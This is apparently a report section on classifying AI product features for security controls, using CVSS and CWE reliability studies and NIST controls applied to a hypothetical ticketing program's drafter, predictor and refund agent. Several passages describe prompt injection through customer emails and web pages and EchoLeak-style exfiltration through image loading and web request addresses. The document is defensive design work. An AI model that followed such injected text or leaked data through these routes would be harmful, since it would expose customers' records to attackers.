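CVSS is a useful warning for anyone designing a scheme, because assessors often disagree even though they answer only a few short questions with fixed answers. *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 196 people who used CVSS at work. Each participant scored four of eight real cases from short descriptions. The study focused on three questions that experienced assessors had called difficult, and measured agreement with Finn's coefficient, which, like kappa, is 1 for perfect agreement.

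| Case | Question | Most common answer | Finn's coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flaw in Google Chrome | Does the attack come over the network or locally? | Network, about 70% | 0.33 |
| Flaw in Adobe Acrobat | Does the attack come over the network or locally? | Locally, about 60% | 0.21 |
| Malicious script in a link | Does the victim have to do something? | Yes, 76% | 0.25 |
| Malicious script stored on a web page | Does the victim have to do something? | Yes, 58% | 0.02 |
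| Five different flaws | Does the harm extend beyond the vulnerable component's authority? | No, about 60% each time | 0.04 to 0.08 |

One participant said of the last question, which CVSS calls "scope", that "if you ask 10 people for their opinion you get 10 coin tosses". According to the CVSS documentation, the scope does change for both script flaws. Most participants got this wrong, so a majority vote wouldn't have solved the problem.

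Individual participants weren't consistent over time either. Nine months later, 59 participants scored two of their earlier cases again, and 68% changed the severity rating of at least one. Of the 118 repeated ratings, 51 were at a different severity level from the first.

Participants with more years of CVSS experience didn't give more correct answers. Those who consulted the documentation while scoring, or knew how the documentation treats special cases, did better, but about 30% had never read it. 57% believed the availability metric covers access to data, which the documentation excludes. Most participants used the online calculator, so a scheme's designers should put definitions and examples beside each question, not in a separate guide.

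CVSS as a whole is probably less inconsistent than the study's results suggest, since Wunder and colleagues deliberately chose difficult questions. The study is still very relevant to AI, because the question about scope resembles one that any scheme for embedded AI has to include: how far can the harm spread beyond the component?

One participant also admitted to forcing a low score by falsely answering that the attack required physical access. A company under pressure to release a feature could do the same, so the scheme should require evidence for each answer, such as a screenshot of the permission settings.

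#### How accurate are CWE types?

Choosing a CWE type is a different task because the analyst must pick from hundreds of overlapping types. Nong, Du and colleagues examined 15,556 flaws in open-source software for *How Reliable Are NVD CWE Labels?* (2026). The flaws came from the National Vulnerability Database (NVD), which NIST runs. They built an AI tool that read each flaw's description, advisory and code fix, then chose a type without seeing the one in the database. A second tool, using a different model, judged the disagreements.

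| Result | Share of flaws |
|---|---|
| Both chose the same type | 49.7% |
| The types differed, but both were defensible | 31.4% |
| The evidence contradicted the database | 3.6% |
| The tool was wrong | 15.3% |

Two of the researchers then checked the 564 flaws where the evidence seemed to contradict the database. They confirmed 434 errors, or 2.8% of the whole sample. The most common error was naming the consequence of a flaw instead of its cause. Outright mistakes therefore seem rare, but two competent analysts could still often choose different types because the types overlap.

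One AI application, for example, displayed a model's answers without cleaning them, so a prompt injection in a web document could run a script in the user's browser. The record lists two types for malicious scripts and also CWE-77, command injection. Nong and colleagues call CWE-77 an error because the attack doesn't involve an operating system command. But MITRE has recommended CWE-77 for most prompt injection on its page about unchecked AI output. The analyst may have followed that advice, and better training wouldn't help when the instructions conflict.

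People agree much more when they answer a narrow question with the evidence in front of them. When the two researchers judged whether each of the 564 types was really wrong, their kappa was 0.87. In *A User-centered Security Evaluation of Copilot* (2023), two people checked programs for each flaw on a short list and reached a kappa of 0.962. The reviewers in both studies worked closely together, so reviewers who hadn't worked together would probably agree less.

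These results favour asking several narrow questions and letting fixed rules determine the class. Small disagreements still add up. If two people agree on each of six answers 95% of the time, and their disagreements are independent, they will agree on all six only about 74% of the time (0.95^6). Designers should therefore measure agreement on each question and also on the resulting controls, because a disagreement that leaves the controls unchanged does little harm. Designers should also compare the buyer's and supplier's answers for the same feature, since they have different information.

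### Testing the scheme against incidents

High repeatability isn't enough, because two people can agree on the wrong classification. A scheme also has to work on incidents its designers didn't use to build it. The designers could test this with known incidents set aside at the start or with new ones as they occur. For each incident, someone who doesn't know what happened classifies the component from the information available the day before the incident. The scheme fails if no value fits or if the recommended controls would have left the attacker's path open.

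The test must hide each incident's outcome from the reviewer. After EchoLeak, anyone would mark Copilot as able to send data out, but the test has to show whether the scheme's questions would have led a reviewer to that answer beforehand. If the scheme handles all of 30 unseen incidents correctly, the rule of three puts its true failure rate below about 10%, provided the incidents are a random sample. Published incidents are not a random sample, because researchers concentrate on popular products.

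The classes should also predict harm. Nickerson and colleagues discuss a proposal that a useful classification should let people infer an item's properties from its class. They consider this desirable but not always necessary. It is necessary for a security scheme, because a company that applies strict controls to a feature because of its class is assuming that features in that class are more dangerous.

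Critics cited by Wunder and colleagues found no empirical or theoretical justification for the CVSS formula, yet CVSS became an industry standard and most participants in the survey called it useful. Wide adoption is therefore poor evidence that a scheme predicts anything.

Predicting real incidents would take a lot of data. To compare two classes with incident rates p₁ and p₂, a common approximation of the number of features needed in each class is:

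n ≈ 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

If 2% of features in the strict class and 1% in the standard class have an incident each year, a one-year study needs about 2,300 features in each class to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Few companies have that many features, and most don't publish their incidents.

The comparison would also be misleading if the controls worked, because strict controls could reduce incidents in the dangerous class until it looked as safe as the other one, and somebody might conclude that the classes were meaningless. Attack tests on copies of the features, with the extra controls switched off, would avoid this problem and need fewer features. If testers could cause serious harm through 20% of the strict features and 5% of the standard ones, about 75 in each class would be enough. The result would depend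 on the testers' skill and wouldn't cover harm without an attacker, but a group of companies could run such a study within months.

### Requirements that conflict

More detail in a classification scheme usually means less agreement. Nickerson and colleagues describe a similar conflict between keeping a taxonomy concise and including enough properties to tell items apart, and they suggest five to nine dimensions as a possible limit.

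The CWE results show the same conflict. Input validation (CWE-20) is so broad that MITRE discourages analysts from using it, and it never matched the tool's more specific choice. But the evidence contradicted it in only 2.6% of cases, compared with 11.9% for one specific kind of memory error. Because a broad class excludes so little, it is rarely wrong but gives a developer little help.

The best way to settle this conflict in a security scheme is to keep a distinction only if it changes a control. Separating $150 refunds from $200 refunds would add work and disagreements without changing what the company does. A limit above which an employee must approve the refund is worth including because it changes who has to act.

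Treating "unknown" as the riskiest value could also put a harmless spelling checker in the same class as an agent that deletes files, just because the checker's supplier answered no questions. A company with 50 such features would soon start ignoring the scheme or inventing answers. The questions should therefore be ones a buyer can usually answer with a short trial. A company could also limit a feature's permissions instead of waiting for the supplier. If the spelling checker has no access to the network or to other files, several unknowns about its model no longer matter.

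A long list of events that force reclassification has a similar drawback, because employees will stop reporting prompt edits if each one requires a full review. The company could use ordinary code to check the permissions, limits and data sources after each change, and have a person review the change only when one of them differs from the record.

Adding new values also makes it harder to compare results over time. If the designers redefine "can act" next year, a company can't tell whether it has more dangerous features or just a new definition. The designers should publish numbered versions, record which version each classification used, and never reuse an old identifier for a new meaning.

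## How would such a scheme classify an ordinary product?

No standards body has published a scheme that meets all these requirements. The scheme below is an illustration assembled from published ones, and nobody has tested it in practice. It classifies the ticketing program's three AI features by five facets, each with three values.

| Facet | First value | Second value | Third value | Adapted from |
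|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source of input | Staff: only employees or the company's own code supply it | Fixed: outsiders supply only numbers or choices that ordinary code can check | Anyone: outsiders supply text, images or files | Meta |
| Data it can read, including training data | Public | One person's: records of the person whose request it is handling | Many people's records, or company secrets | Meta; Kressel and colleagues |
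| Power to act | None: a person decides what happens next | Limited: it can change something or send data out, within limits that ordinary code enforces | Broad: no such limits | Meta; AWS's agentic matrix; TR 5469 |
| Who controls the model | The company, which trains it | A vendor that gives notice of changes | A vendor that can change it without notice | AWS's generative matrix |
| How its output is checked | By a person, before it takes effect | By ordinary code | Not at all | Meta; RAND |

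Training data counts as data the component can read because Kressel and colleagues treat a model as no less sensitive than the data it learned from. The distinction between limited and broad power follows TR 5469, which is less strict when engineers can verify a barrier between the model and the harm. The value for code checks comes from RAND's list for external products, which includes validating a model's output with deterministic code, which always gives the same result for the same input.

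An unknown answer counts as the third value. Answers also describe what a component is able to do, even if it rarely does it.

### From 243 combinations to six control sets

Five facets with three values each give 3^5, or 243, combinations, and nobody would write 243 lists of controls. Instead, every component gets a basic set, and three rules can add to it:

- **Training data:** outsiders supply the input, and the company trains the model.
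- **Model change:** the vendor can replace the model without notice, the component can act, and no person checks its output.
- **Containment:** the component receives anyone's text, can read data that isn't public, and can act. These are the three properties in Meta's Rule of Two.

A fourth rule, the hold, stops a release. It applies to a component under the containment rule if nothing checks the output. It also applies if only code checks the output and the component has broad power or can read many people's records. The team then has to change at least one of the answers, for example by removing a permission.

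| Result | Combinations |
|---|---|
| Basic set only | 137 |
| Basic and training data | 42 |
| Basic and model change | 28 |
| Basic and containment | 9 |
| Basic, containment and training data | 5 |
| Basic, containment and model change | 1 |
| On hold | 21 |

These counts show that a team has to maintain only four lists. They are counts of combinations, not products, so they don't mean that most AI features need only the basic set. Each distinction between neighbouring values is worth keeping because it changes the result for at least one combination.

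NIST's *Control Baselines for Information Systems and Organizations* supports grouping controls this way because a security need rarely depends on a single control. The document also determines which of the controls below are in the moderate baseline.

| Control set | In the moderate baseline | Outside it | Need that no catalogued control meets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | CM-8 (inventory), AC-6 (least privilege), AU-2 (logging), CM-4 (impact analyses) | SI-15 (output filtering), AC-4(9) (human reviews, if a person checks the output) | A maximum attack success rate |
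| Training data | CM-5 (restrictions on who can make changes), SI-7 (integrity checks) | SR-4 (provenance), SA-15(1) (quality metrics), CM-4(1) (separate test environment) | A scan that rules out targeted poisoning |
| Model change | SR-8 (notification agreements) | SR-5(2) (assessment before an update), CA-7(3) (trend analyses), CA-8 (penetration testing) | Proof of which weights produced an answer |
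| Containment | AC-3 (access enforcement), AC-4 (information flow), SC-7(5) (block connections by default), SI-10 (input validation) | SC-7(10) (preventing exfiltration), SI-10(6) (injection prevention) | A boundary between instructions and data inside the model |

Ten of the 21 controls are outside the moderate baseline. Two of those, CM-4(1) and CA-8, are in the high baseline, and the other eight are in no security baseline. NIST published the baselines in September 2020 and updated them that December (NIST, 2020), before language models became common in products.

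The choice of controls is a judgement, and other specialists would choose differently. Kressel and colleagues identified 100 controls, 78 of which are in the moderate baseline according to their table. Their list omits SI-15 and SC-7(10), although both are directly relevant to a leak like EchoLeak.

### Classifying the three features

Suppose the drafter and the agent use the same hosted model, whose vendor has agreed to announce changes to it. The drafter receives one customer's email and some public help articles. The agent's database account can open any order, and the payment code enforces the $200 limit.

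| | Priority predictor | Reply drafter | Refund agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of input | Anyone | Anyone | Anyone |
| Data it can read | Many people's | One person's | Many people's |
| Power to act | None | None | Limited |
| Who controls the model | The company | Vendor, with notice | Vendor, with notice |
| Output check | None | Person | Code |
| Result | Basic and training data | Basic only | On hold |

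#### The priority predictor

Customers write the tickets that the predictor learns from, so the training data rule applies. Under SR-4, the company records which tickets went into each version of the model and who assigned their priorities. CM-5 limits who can change those records, and SI-7 covers the files' fingerprints. Under CM-4(1), the company runs the old and new versions on the same tickets in a separate environment before deploying the new one.

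NIST's draft overlay for predictive AI adds useful detail to AC-6, suggesting separate identities for the training process and the scoring service, each with access only to the data it needs. An intruder who took over the scoring service then couldn't rewrite the training tickets. No control in the set would reliably reveal a few carefully poisoned tickets, but a wrong score only makes somebody wait longer.

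#### The reply drafter

The drafter needs only the basic set of controls because an employee reads every draft. That review is a control, AC-4(9), so the company would have to reclassify the drafter if it dropped the review.

The value "none" for power is correct only if the window that shows the draft doesn't load images from the web. EchoLeak used image loading, so the assessor should test the window with a draft that contains an image address. SI-15 would cover the code that removes such addresses.

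Kressel and colleagues would give the drafter a different list. For indirect prompt injection, they name six controls: least privilege, log review, restrictions on changes, malicious code protection, monitoring and input validation. All six are in the moderate baseline, so a company that had implemented the baseline would have no controls to add.

#### The refund agent

The agent is on hold because its account can open every customer's orders and only code checks what it does. The company could have an employee approve each refund, but that is slow, and a control number for this kind of approval is hard to find. The closest is AC-3(2), dual authorisation, which requires two people to approve.

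The easier solution is to apply AC-6 to the database account, so that the agent can open only the orders of the customer who sent the ticket. This changes "many people's" to "one person's" in the agent's classification, so it needs the basic and containment sets.

AC-3 and SI-10 cover the payment code's checks, which should include whether the order belongs to that customer. SI-10(6) can keep the agent's output from running as a command in the order database, but despite its name, it can't stop an email from influencing the model.

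The company should also cap the daily total. The catalogue has no control specifically for this, but the company can write the cap into its rules under AC-3. With a $10,000 cap, attackers could take at most that much in a day, even if every attempt succeeded.

### The vendor replaces the hosted model

Suppose the company's weekly test inputs start producing different outputs. The vendor confirms that it replaced the model, kept the old name and forgot to send the notice. This incident contradicts the earlier classification, so "vendor, with notice" becomes "vendor, without notice" for both features.

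The drafter's control sets stay the same, because it can't act and an employee still reads the drafts. The agent now falls under the model change rule as well as the containment rule. Its combination is the only one of the 243 that needs both control sets without being on hold.

The team has to do the following:

1. Switch the agent to suggestions that an employee approves.
2. Confirm that the order check, the $200 limit and the daily cap are all in the payment code and still work.
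3. Repeat the attack tests on both features.
4. Add model changes to the events that the vendor must announce under SR-8, with a penalty for silence.
5. Turn automatic refunds back on if the tests are good enough.

SR-5(2) calls for an assessment before an update, which is impossible when the update is unannounced. The fallback is trend analysis under CA-7(3), since a sudden change in the drafts or the refund rate may indicate a new model. Kressel and colleagues note that who supplies and hosts a model can limit the ways to manage changes to it.

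If the vendor had given notice, no facet value would have changed, and the team could have repeated the tests before the new model handled any real tickets.

### The reply drafter gains web access

Next, the company lets the drafter look up parcels on couriers' websites. The support workers see this as a small improvement because they still read and send every reply.

| Facet | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
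| Source of input | Anyone | Anyone |
| Data it can read | One person's | One person's |
| Power to act | None | Broad |
| Who controls the model | Vendor, without notice | Vendor, without notice |
| Output check | Person | None |

An assessor could easily overlook both changes. Web access lets the drafter send data out as well as read it, because the address in each request can contain data. The employee's check doesn't cover these requests, because the drafter makes them before the employee sees anything. The containment, model change and hold rules all apply, so the company can't release the feature in this form.

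One solution, suggested by Meta's ban on made-up web addresses for its travel assistant, is to have ordinary code in the ticketing program take the parcel number from the order record, check its format and build the courier's address itself. The drafter's power would then be limited, and code would check its requests. The drafter would have the same five values as the refund agent, and the same control sets.

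SC-7(5) would block every site except the couriers'. That alone wouldn't be enough, because in EchoLeak the stolen text went out through a service on an approved site.

The update creates a new danger, but the first row stays the same because that facet was already at its third and highest value. Before the update, the person who wrote the email was usually the person whose data the drafter held, so a customer who tricked it into leaking data would mostly get his own. Now the author of a web page can try to steal the customer's data. The team would notice this danger only because the power to act changed at the same time, so the record should also list who can write the input.

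Some of this checking could be automatic. Meta suggests that developers could label each tool with whichever of Meta's three properties it involves, so that policy determines whether an action succeeds, fails or needs approval. Connecting a tool labelled "communicates externally" to the drafter would have triggered a review, provided the tool's developer had labelled it honestly.

### Where two assessors could disagree

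The predictor's power to act is the hardest property to rate. One assessor could rate it "none" because a worker decides what to do with each ticket, while another could rate it "limited" because the score reorders the queue without anyone's approval. A "limited" rating would put the predictor on hold, because it also learned from many people's tickets and nothing checks its scores.

"None" is the better answer for an ordinary support queue. In an emergency call centre, where a delay could kill somebody, reordering the queue should count as an action. The definition therefore needs a sentence on delay, with both cases as examples.

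Other disagreements are harmless. For example, an assessor who forgot the predictor's training data might say that it reads only one person's ticket at a time, but would still arrive at the same set of controls.

Changing one answer at a time shows where accuracy matters most. Each feature has ten possible single changes, two for each facet. Five of them alter the predictor's result and three alter the drafter's, as first classified. Nine alter the result for the refund agent with its narrower database access. A company with little time for second opinions should therefore use it on the features that can take actions.

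### What a buyer can't find out

A business that buys the ticketing program can answer the first two questions fairly well from the settings and a trial account. It can also see that the agent pays refunds and that an employee sends the drafts. It probably can't see whether the $200 limit is in the payment code or in the prompt.

A trial wouldn't show whether the limit is in the code. Even if 300 attempts to get a larger refund all failed, the model could be following the prompt very reliably. Until the supplier provides evidence, the output check counts as "none" and the agent stays on hold.

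The buyer can also set a limit with its own payment provider. The agent then can't exceed that limit whatever the supplier's code does, and the buyer can verify the limit without the supplier's help. The buyer has no comparable check on the model's weights or on whether the supplier trained the predictor on other customers' tickets.

### When the drafter's output feeds the refund agent

Suppose the agent now works from the drafter's summaries of the emails. The summaries still count as anyone's text, and an employee no longer reads the drafter's output before the agent can issue a refund.

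The company could restrict the summary to one of five refund reasons, which ordinary code can check. Under the scheme as written, the agent's input would then count as "fixed" and the containment rule would no longer apply, even though a customer could still trick the drafter into choosing the most generous reason. To prevent this, the scheme needs another rule that treats two components as one if they pass data to each other without a person checking it, and assigns the pair the riskier of their two values for each facet.

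Errors can also build up from step to step without any attacker, a separate problem that the Frontier Model Forum warns about. If the drafter misreads 2% of emails and the agent mishandles 3% of the summaries it receives, about 4.9% of cases go wrong (1 − 0.98 × 0.97), assuming the errors are independent and don't cancel out.

The payment code would catch a wrong order number, but not a summary saying that a parcel never arrived when the customer had written that it arrived late. A refund based on that summary could pass every check in the containment set, so the company would have to compare a sample of refunds with the original emails.

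### What the overall impact level would have told the team

Customers' emails and order records are rated moderate for confidentiality, so the whole program has a moderate impact level if nothing in it rates higher. All three features would so start from the same baseline of controls. NIST groups controls by impact level because a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability usually affects the other two. That is a good reason to treat a server as a whole, but it doesn't help the team tell a drafter from an agent.

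The team would still have got 11 of the 21 controls from the baseline, including those that do most to contain the refund agent. A careful engineer who applied AC-6 would probably have restricted the agent's database account without any new scheme. The baseline wouldn't have included output filtering, human review of drafts or provenance for the training tickets.

Neither change would have altered the impact level, since the program held the same information before and after. The team's list of controls would have stayed the same when the drafter gained web access. CM-4 would have required an analysis of the change, but some analysts might not have noticed that a web request can carry data out.

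Raising the whole program to high would have added only two of the ten missing controls, penetration testing and the separate test environment. It would also have added controls for the rest of the program, such as one on the power levels of wireless antennas.

NIST describes the baselines as a starting point and encourages organisations to add controls after a risk assessment. A skilled team could therefore have identified all 21 controls by itself, but it would have had to work out which controls each feature needed and repeat this after each change.
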